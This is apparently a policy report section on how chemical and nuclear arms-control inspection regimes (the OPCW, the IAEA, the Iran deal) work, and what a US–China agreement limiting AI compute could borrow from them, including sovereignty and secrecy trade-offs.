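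Each party declares any chemical weapons it holds, any plants that made them, and the industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 mainly covers their ingredients, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk but armies have also used as weapons.

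The OPCW's own staff, the Technical Secretariat, inspect a selection of the industrial sites. A plant on the Schedule 2 list gets at least 48 hours' notice, and a Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours. The inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs that it has made anything from Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) says that the Secretariat also monitors trade in the listed chemicals. Like most large AI data centres, most of these plants belong to private companies, so the OPCW has long experience of inspecting businesses that have done nothing wrong and have trade secrets to protect.

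Inspectors measured the declared weapons that went into each destruction plant and watched the process until the agents could not be recovered. The United States was the last country with a declared stockpile to finish, in July 2023. The United States and Russia had both missed their final deadline of 2012, and Albania had missed its 2007 deadline, though its stockpile was only sixteen tons. But other members knew how much remained, and they generally treated the delays as practical failures rather than attempts to keep the weapons.

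The verified destruction of chemical weapons is the strongest evidence that great powers will let an international body inspect them under the same rules as everyone else, but it only partly applies to AI. The United States and Russia had largely lost interest in using chemical weapons by the 1990s, so inspectors were watching them dispose of something they no longer wanted. Data centres, by contrast, are among the most valuable things the United States and China are now building.

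### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Routine OPCW inspections have the same weakness as the IAEA's had in Iraq, because they cover only declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

The accuser sends its request to the director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments. The Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection if it thinks the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, this takes three quarters of the members, or 31 votes, so an inspection can go ahead with the support of only eleven governments. If the Council had to approve each request by its usual two-thirds majority, fourteen governments could block one.

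The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice of the team's arrival. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, but it can take up to 108 hours to let them inside. The inspectors watch the exits while they wait. The state can also cover equipment or restrict access to particular rooms to protect unrelated secrets. The inspectors report to the Council, which decides whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

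In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the director-general reported that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. None appears to have requested one by early December 2026 either. The Secretariat's staff can't start one without a party's request, since the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as the OPCW (2025) told its Council in October of that year.

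States hesitate to request an inspection partly because a request is a public accusation that may fail. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it removed the evidence in the days before they entered. An accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence to show the inspectors where to look. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it had never requested an inspection to prove it.

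Governments also have milder options, such as asking another state for clarification or asking the OPCW to help with an incident on their own soil. The Secretariat has run what its director-general calls ad hoc operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries wanted the inspectors to come, so the operations are weak evidence of what would happen with an unwilling host.

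The latest test is Sudan, whose army used chemical weapons in 2024, the United States concluded. Sudan denies this. In July 2026 the United States demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). It also confirmed a second round of sanctions and rejected Sudan's plan to investigate itself. But there is no public sign that it made the formal request that would have obliged Sudan to let the inspectors in.

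In November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference of members that some members had asked Sudan for clarification and that its answers still lacked detail (The Leader, *No Seat in The Hague*, 2026). The convention's strongest tool remained unused, although at least one government was apparently certain that a violation had occurred.

The threat of a challenge inspection did not stop Syria's government from hiding a large part of its programme, which makes it hard to believe that these inspections deter cheating when no one requests them. The INF Treaty's short-notice visits avoided some of the difficulty of requesting an inspection because each side had an annual quota it could use without accusing anyone. A quota of that kind would probably be more useful to an AI agreement than a procedure that begins with an allegation.

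### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under Western pressure after poison gas attacks during its civil war. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the declared stockpile. The Secretariat soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration and spent more than a decade asking about them. It came to suspect about 100 more sites, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

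Chemical attacks also continued. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a law article, cites a count of at least 336 during the war. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions, but their task was only to establish whether an attack had taken place. A separate body that the Security Council had set up with the OPCW identified those responsible until Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017.

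In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia called the decision illegitimate. Orakhelashvili (2020) sets out Russia's main reasons: the decision intruded on the Security Council's role, exceeded the OPCW's powers, and had the support of only 82 of the 193 members. The last objection is the weakest, because the decision needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, and just 24 members voted against it. The other 87 abstained or were absent.

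The objection about the Security Council is more substantial, because the 2018 vote in effect restored a power that a Russian veto had just removed. Whether that was an abuse or a sensible fix depends on whether a permanent member of the Council should be able to stop an investigation of its ally. The issue would probably recur with AI, since China has also complained about how the OPCW makes decisions. China Daily (2025) quoted a Chinese official as saying that "politicization" was threatening the organization's tradition of consensus and that members were too quick to call for votes.

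The new investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one in the town of Saraqib in February 2018. The Executive Council had demanded that Syria correct its declaration, and the director-general had to report within 100 days on whether it had complied, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Syria denied everything, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. Assad still did not open the undeclared sites.

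They became accessible only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in, and the investigators who had named perpetrators made their first visit to Damascus in February 2025. Experts from Assad's programme told them about hidden material. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, which showed that the Secretariat had been right to distrust the declaration. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that by August OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs.

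The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, 19 of the Secretariat's 26 questions about the declaration were still open at the end of June, so Syria had not fully met the condition that members set in 2021. The Council evidently chose to reward the new government's cooperation. This may well have been wise, but it was a political decision by governments rather than a finding by inspectors.

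The OPCW's power to name perpetrators also remains narrow. The British government accuses Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators have led the investigation, with technical help from the OPCW. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

### How independent are they?

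When people call the IAEA and the OPCW independent, they may be referring to who appoints the inspectors' leaders, who pays the inspectors, who grants them access, who judges compliance, or who enforces the result. The table scores each body's formal rules. A score of 2 means the staff can act on their own authority, 1 means member governments decide together and none has a veto, and 0 means one government can lawfully block the step.

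| Part of independence | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the head | 1: the Board appoints, and the full membership approves | 1: the full membership appoints, on the Council's recommendation |
| Paying | 1: members share the cost, and some give extra | 1: members share the cost, and some give extra |
| Getting access | 2 at declared sites in most states; 0 in the nuclear-weapon states | 2 for routine visits; 1 for challenge inspections |
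| Judging a breach | 1: the Board votes, after the staff report | 1: the Council or the full membership votes, after the staff report |
| Enforcing | 0: sanctions need the Security Council | 1 for suspending a member's rights; 0 for UN sanctions |

The scores for access overstate what inspectors can do in practice. A state can refuse them unlawfully, as North Korea did, or delay them with paperwork. OPCW members must give its inspectors two-year visas, but as of May 2025 about a quarter of members had either issued shorter ones or not provided full information. Both systems also allow a host to object to individual inspectors in advance.

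Extra contributions give donors some influence over what an inspectorate does. Britain has given £3.5 million to the OPCW's fund for Syria since Assad fell, according to the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The members want this work done, but a government with other priorities and less money can't direct the staff in the same way.

Accused governments can also sit on the bodies that judge them. Sudan was a member of the OPCW's Executive Council when the United States accused it there in July 2026 and questioned whether it should have any part in guiding the organisation. Member states can eventually vote such a government off the council. Russia lost its seat for the first time in 2023, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Moscow. Sudan failed to win a seat in the November 2026 election.

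Enforcement would be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Both inspectorates can take a serious violation to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI inspectorate used the same route, either country could veto sanctions against itself, even if the inspectorate's staff reported that the country had broken a compute ceiling and its board agreed.

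## A deal among a few states checked by the IAEA: Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which included a way round the Security Council veto, is the main case in which rival states negotiated limits among themselves and left an existing inspectorate to check them. Iran reached the deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA), in Vienna with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as coordinator. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, most of them for ten to fifteen years. In return, the other parties agreed to lift sanctions they had imposed over that programme.

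### Limits, monitors and a commission

The governments set the limits themselves. Most of these limits were on uranium enrichment, in which fast-spinning machines called centrifuges raise the proportion of uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060, all of the oldest model | 10 years |
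| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Extracting plutonium from spent fuel | None | 15 years |

An inspector can check limits like these by counting machines, weighing uranium and measuring how enriched it is. But Iran also promised not to use computer models to simulate a nuclear explosive, and the section of the deal that contains this promise gives no method for checking it. Inspectors would have had to rely on the general procedure for suspicious sites. An AI agreement would depend heavily on similar rules about what computers may be used for.

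The IAEA did the monitoring. Besides ordinary safeguards, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to allow daily visits to Natanz for 15 years. The IAEA could use seals and meters that transmitted their readings electronically. Its inspectors would also track uranium from the ore stage for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20. A secret enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have had to hide the supply of both as well as the plant itself.

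The IAEA reported its findings to its own Board and to the Security Council, but left each party to judge whether Iran had broken the deal. Disputes went to a Joint Commission made up of the seven governments and the EU. Under *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the commission met every quarter in private and took most decisions by consensus. It also reviewed sales of sensitive equipment to Iran. The deal left a small role for national inspectors, because a state that sold Iran equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses could itself check how Iran was using it.

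### Twenty-four days to open a suspected site

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, reproduces the procedure for places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first explained its suspicion and asked Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, with reasons, and Iran could propose another way to settle the question. If the two had not agreed within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to do it, so the process could take up to 24 days from the request.

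Five of the eight votes were enough. The United States, the three European governments and the EU had exactly five, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. But none of them could start the procedure, so a government with a suspicion had to persuade the IAEA to make the request.

Critics of the deal objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. This is more worrying for computer simulations or tests with ordinary explosives than for work with uranium, which swabs could still reveal. The delay could also have been longer than 24 days, because the deadline ran from the request for access and the questions that came before it had no time limit.

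### Snapback

A party that thought another was breaking the deal could complain to the Joint Commission, and then to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board whose opinion was not binding. If the dispute was not resolved in about 35 days, the complaining government could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the UN sanctions lifted. If it did not, all the earlier UN sanctions on Iran would return automatically, a mechanism diplomats called snapback.

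Snapback reversed the effect of a veto. The Security Council would vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so an American, British or French veto would restore them, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

Snapback had serious drawbacks as a penalty. The deal had no lighter UN penalty for smaller breaches, and Iran had warned that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Snapback also gave Iran no way to penalize the United States. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could stop keeping its own, but a complaint to the Security Council could only bring back sanctions on Iran itself. The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect.

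### Why the inspectors were not American

Iran agreed to accept between 130 and 150 IAEA inspectors and to "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. It had not had diplomatic relations with the United States since 1980, so this wording let it exclude Americans even from the IAEA's teams.

Iran had reasons to prefer IAEA inspectors to American ones. American inspectors would have worked for a government that had repeatedly threatened to use force against the sites they were visiting. They would also have singled Iran out, when the deal promised that it would eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Iran already had a duty to admit the IAEA under the NPT.

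The arrangement also suited the United States, because the IAEA already had instruments, records and a legal right of entry in Iran. Its findings were also more likely than American ones to persuade Russia and China, whose cooperation had made the sanctions effective. Since the inspectors belonged to an international body, Iran had no basis for demanding that its own officials visit American sites in return. The United States could still watch Iran with its own intelligence services and pass leads to the IAEA.

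### From compliance to war

The main limits took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within them, apart from two small excesses of heavy water that year. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected mainly to the deal's terms, including the expiry dates and the absence of limits on missiles, so the inspectors' good reports did not change his mind. The IAEA continued to report that Iran was keeping within the limits for about a year after the withdrawal. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback. Most of the Security Council rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal, although Resolution 2231 lists it by name as a participant.

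Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed IAEA cameras. Inspectors could still check declared nuclear material, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Even so, they inspected almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That is roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, and enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

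On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure, over years of investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors have never seen the plant or confirmed its exact location.

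The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that nothing allows a state to suspend its safeguards agreement, according to an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

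Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo on 9 September 2025 and agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared sites. By then Britain, France and Germany had already triggered snapback. UN sanctions returned at the end of the month, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Iran rejects the legal basis for their return, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an article from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. On 20 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told Grossi that the Cairo arrangement was over.

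The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear sites. The fighting eased in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Inspectors have continued to work at the Bushehr nuclear power station, the main exception to the shutdown of inspections.

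On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had put off doing so three times since finding Iran in non-compliance, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In October Grossi briefed the Council and asked Iran for immediate access to verify its nuclear material, including the roughly 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the Yeni Şafak article *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Russia and China had voted against putting the subject on the agenda, but they could not veto a procedural vote.

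The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still could not establish the location of that uranium or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. It could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, though this is different from finding that Iran had diverted any. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn strikes on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

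### Did delegation fail?

On the most favourable interpretation, delegating inspection to the IAEA worked until a party left the deal. While the deal was in full force, the IAEA answered the questions the parties had given it, and none of them had to trust another's inspectors. When the United States withdrew in 2018, American inspectors would almost certainly have gone home, but the IAEA kept full access for almost three more years and reduced access for another four. New START's inspections had no such protection. The world knows how much highly enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025 largely because the inspectors did not work for the government that withdrew.

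The split between the great powers weakened enforcement against Iran, but the immediate causes of the loss of monitoring there were the bombing and Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges similar action unlikely now, since Russia and China both have vetoes and joined Iran in condemning the new referral. The IAEA still works elsewhere despite this split. Grossi told the Council that IAEA inspectors had visited more than 1,400 facilities in the previous year and that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states.

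Iran's broadest complaint against the IAEA is that the agency's warnings helped Iran's enemies justify war. The Business Times reports that attacks followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. No independent confirmation of this accusation is public.

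Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2026 that the agency had known about Iran's nuclear material "to the last gram" before the US and Israeli attacks. He said it was now blaming Iran, the victim, for a loss of knowledge that the attackers had caused. TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı* reports that he contrasted the IAEA's silence about these attacks with the roughly ten resolutions it passed condemning Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Iran, China and Russia jointly asked for credible assurances against further attacks before inspections fully resume, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.

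Grossi replies that nuclear sites must never be attacked and that Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors. During the June 2025 strikes, he said publicly that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. In November 2026, the State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to Tehran that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

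The timing of the 2025 finding may have made it useful to the attackers, but it doesn't show that the finding was false or that anyone at the IAEA wrote it to help them. The Board's member governments made the non-compliance decision. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, is also right that the NPT does not make inspections conditional on a political statement from the IAEA. Najafi has a stronger case on the loss of knowledge, which began with the strikes. Even so, Iran has kept inspectors out of sites that Grossi says they have long been ready to revisit.

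### What a US–China AI deal could borrow

Resolution 2231 states that the Iran deal should not set a precedent for any other state. The biggest obstacle to copying the deal is that inspectors checked only Iran. The other parties owed Iran sanctions relief, but nobody asked the IAEA to verify that they provided it. A compute ceiling would bind both the United States and China, so inspectors would need access to both. Neither country opened any sites to inspectors under the Iran deal, so the deal is no evidence that either would agree to this.

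The two countries would also have to create an inspectorate, or adapt an existing body, before they could delegate work to it. When the Iran deal began, the IAEA already had trained staff, equipment and long experience of the country.

Snapback in its original form would not transfer easily either. It depended on existing UN sanctions, and the United States and China are unlikely to approve sanctions against themselves for the Security Council to suspend. They could still use a penalty that takes effect unless the parties agree to stop it. For example, if one country refused access to a data centre and the dispute was unresolved after a fixed period, the other could be released from the compute ceiling. As with Iran, the penalty could end the agreement it was meant to protect.

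With only two parties, the Joint Commission's voting rule could leave disputes deadlocked, as could happen in New START's commission. The United States and China would therefore need neutral members, and both would have to accept being outvoted.

The deadline for access would be easier to adopt in an AI agreement, though 24 days would suit some rules better than others. A state would struggle to remove tens of thousands of chips from a data center in that time without the trucks showing up in satellite images. But it could copy a model elsewhere and delete the records of a training run within hours, so a limit on compute would need either much faster access or records that the host could not alter.

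Tracking AI chips from the factory is closely parallel to tracking centrifuge parts and uranium ore. An AI agreement could also divide the work the same way, with governments negotiating a numerical limit and inspectors checking compliance, provided that inspectors can measure what the rule limits.

An AI agreement might also need a promise not to attack declared sites, which the Iran deal lacked. A register of data centres would give a rival their locations, and after the strikes on Iran a government could reasonably fear that it was handing over a list of targets. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992.

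## What each model costs a state in sovereignty

A state that accepts verification can give up sovereignty in four ways. It admits foreigners to places it would otherwise keep closed. It exposes secrets, such as a list of data centres that a rival could use for targeting, and some of these secrets have nothing to do with the agreement. It lets others judge its conduct, and it may have to live under rules that others can change.

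| Cost | Reciprocal verification | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting foreigners | A rival's own officials enter | International staff enter, and the host can reject individuals |
| Exposing secrets | The rival learns them directly | The staff learn them, and a rival with a source among the staff may too |
| Letting others judge | The rival forms an opinion that binds nobody else | A board of governments can vote that the state is in breach |
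| Living under changed rules | Nothing changes without the state's consent | A majority can change some of the rules |

Under reciprocal verification, a state judges compliance for itself but must let a rival's officers into its sites. Under an international inspectorate, the inspectors work for an organisation the state belongs to, but a board that may include the state's rivals votes on their findings.

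Handing judgement to a board is what lawyers call delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define it as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body, which can be a council of governments as well as a permanent staff. They list eight kinds of authority, including monitoring, regulating and settling disputes. An inspectorate that only counted chips would be monitoring. If it also set the pass mark for safety tests, it would be regulating, and the parties would have given up much more sovereignty.

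They also point out that a precise agreement may delegate less. A treaty that sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves a board much less to decide than one that requires "adequate" safety tests. Governments can give up even less sovereignty with a softer agreement, one with vaguer duties, no binding force or a weaker body to apply it. Soft agreements are easier to reach and give states time to learn how the rules work in practice. But inspectors can't easily check compliance with a vague duty, so a state that wants its rival checked has to accept some precise duties itself.

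Changing the rules would probably require states to give up more sovereignty under an AI agreement than it has under the chemical weapons treaty. The OPCW's members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, which is how they gave its staff the power to name perpetrators in Syria despite Russia's objections. An AI agreement would need frequent revision, because better algorithms would steadily increase what developers could do within any fixed compute ceiling. Requiring unanimity for every change would let the United States or China block a tighter ceiling, while majority voting might bind either country to a limit it had never accepted.

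A state that freely signs a treaty it can leave is arguably using its sovereignty, not losing it. This is largely true of control over access, judgement and rules, which the state recovers by withdrawing, but it doesn't recover any secrets it has revealed.

### Enough to prove compliance, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the exposure of secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that because arms races are expensive, two states should both do better by negotiating the outcome they expect from the race and saving the money. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state could prove its good faith by opening its territory to the other side.

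To deter cheating, monitoring must give the other side a good enough chance of catching it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. But an inspector who comes to look for banned weapons may also learn where a base is weak or how other weapons work, and the inspecting side can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. The security requirement is therefore that openness must not help the inspecting side so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the agreement. If proving compliance takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

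The model behind the argument gives each requirement a formula. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a host will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off the host would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished. By avoiding a conflict, the agreement creates a surplus S, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance.

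In an invented example, the two states are disputing something worth 100. A war now would leave the inspecting side with 70 and the host with 20, and destroy the other 10. A host that had managed to arm could get 80. G is therefore 60 and S is 10. If an attempt costs 0.5 and has a 5 per cent chance of success, the condition becomes 0.5 + 9.5τ ≥ 2.5, so the chance of detection must be at least 21 per cent.

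The host could also expel the inspectors and then arm openly, which would be worth 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 − 0.5 = 22.5 to it. It would therefore need at least 22.5 of the 100 to stay in the agreement, which leaves at most 77.5 for the inspecting state. If the inspectors learned enough to raise that state's expected result from a war above 77.5, no division would keep both states in the agreement.

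In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspection reveals only whether the host is complying. This holds even if cheating would be quick and decisive, because the host can accept more inspection until cheating is nearly certain to be detected. Only one state can arm in the basic version, but an online appendix shows that the main results hold when both can, which is closer to the case of the United States and China.

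### Iraq, the interwar navies and the first INF talks

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing UN inspectors, almost always at places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened.

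Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to catch serious cheating. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how low its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

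The two rounds of INF negotiations can be compared because they dealt with the same subject. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans asked for much narrower access, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

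### Objections

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues more simply that agreements are scarce because states with hostile aims won't limit capabilities they consider critical to those aims. Coe and Vaynman would reply that intentions don't matter if monitoring is good enough, since a hostile state would expect to be caught. The INF case can't settle this, because the inspection proposals and the Soviet leadership changed at about the same time. Vaynman has since written more about politics. Her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

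The Iraq case is strong evidence that Saddam feared inspection, but much weaker evidence that removing that fear would have prevented the war, since Washington also wanted him gone. Coe and Vaynman's three cases cover almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures how large those arms races were, not how much of the arming better inspection could have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes another obstacle, the fear that a government which seems eager for arms control will have to make concessions in some other dispute to get it.

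The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could easily have a high rate, because a permitted use of chips can closely resemble a forbidden one.

There is still good evidence in all three cases for the central claim that states fear what inspectors will learn and limit inspections accordingly. I am less confident that this fear is the *main* reason arms control is rare than that it is a common one.

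### Would an inspectorate avoid the trade-off?

In principle, a third party could see everything and tell the other side only whether the host was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that both states would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep what they saw secret because of American infiltration. Iran has made a similar, unconfirmed accusation against the IAEA, and a host that believes its inspectors are compromised will behave much as Iraq did.

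An international inspectorate reduces the loss of secrets only to the extent that it can keep member states' intelligence services out. Whether it can do so depends on recruitment, computer security and who handles the raw data. Reciprocal inspection offers no such protection, because inspectors must tell their own government what they saw.

### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where the limited activity is small, quick, easily mistaken for civilian work, and carried out at a site that holds other secrets. Cyber weapons, they say, are much harder to limit than warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that cooperation over technologies with both civilian and military uses is hardest when the two uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the wider economy.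 AI fits that description fairly well.

How much a state would have to reveal depends on the rule being checked. Inspectors counting chips for a register wouldn't need to touch the computers, but they might learn about a site's power supply, cooling and layout, which would help someone plan an attack on it. Inspectors checking a compute ceiling might see logs and code from a training run, which could reveal the developer's algorithmic secrets, the methods it uses to get more capability from the same compute. Checking a ban on deploying unsafe models would bring inspectors even closer to the model itself.

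Copied model weights are also easier to use than a missile's design. After a Soviet inspector measured an American missile, his government still had to build one, but a government whose inspector copied a model's weights could run the model that week if it had enough chips. Coe and Vaynman expected inspections to be safer for states where private firms own the relevant sites, but in AI, private firms hold many of the most important secrets.

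The problem may be smaller than this suggests. In the model, what matters is how much inspection adds to what the rival already knows. If foreign hackers had already stolen an AI model, showing it to an inspector would reveal little more. The same is true of models whose weights are published. Since most Chinese developers publish theirs, the United States might have more model secrets to lose than China, though Chinese firms could still want to protect their training methods, and Beijing could want to protect its military systems. Technical methods that confirm a fact about a computation without revealing its contents could also help, if they work.

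### How American law limits inspectors

The United States has already tried to give up less sovereignty, in ways that weaken inspection. In 1998, a year after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act to implement the convention. The act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

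The act also bans sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The OPCW uses laboratories in several countries so that an accused government can't control the analysis. If American samples stay in America, other states have to trust American laboratories to determine whether the United States has cheated. An equivalent rule for AI would let inspectors examine training records only on American computers. That would protect the records well, but Chinese officials would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the machines.

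The American version of the Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, has a broader exception. The United States can exclude the IAEA from activities with direct national security significance, and from locations and information associated with them. In an AI agreement, "associated with" could cover commercial data centres that rent computing power to the Pentagon. China would presumably demand the same exception.

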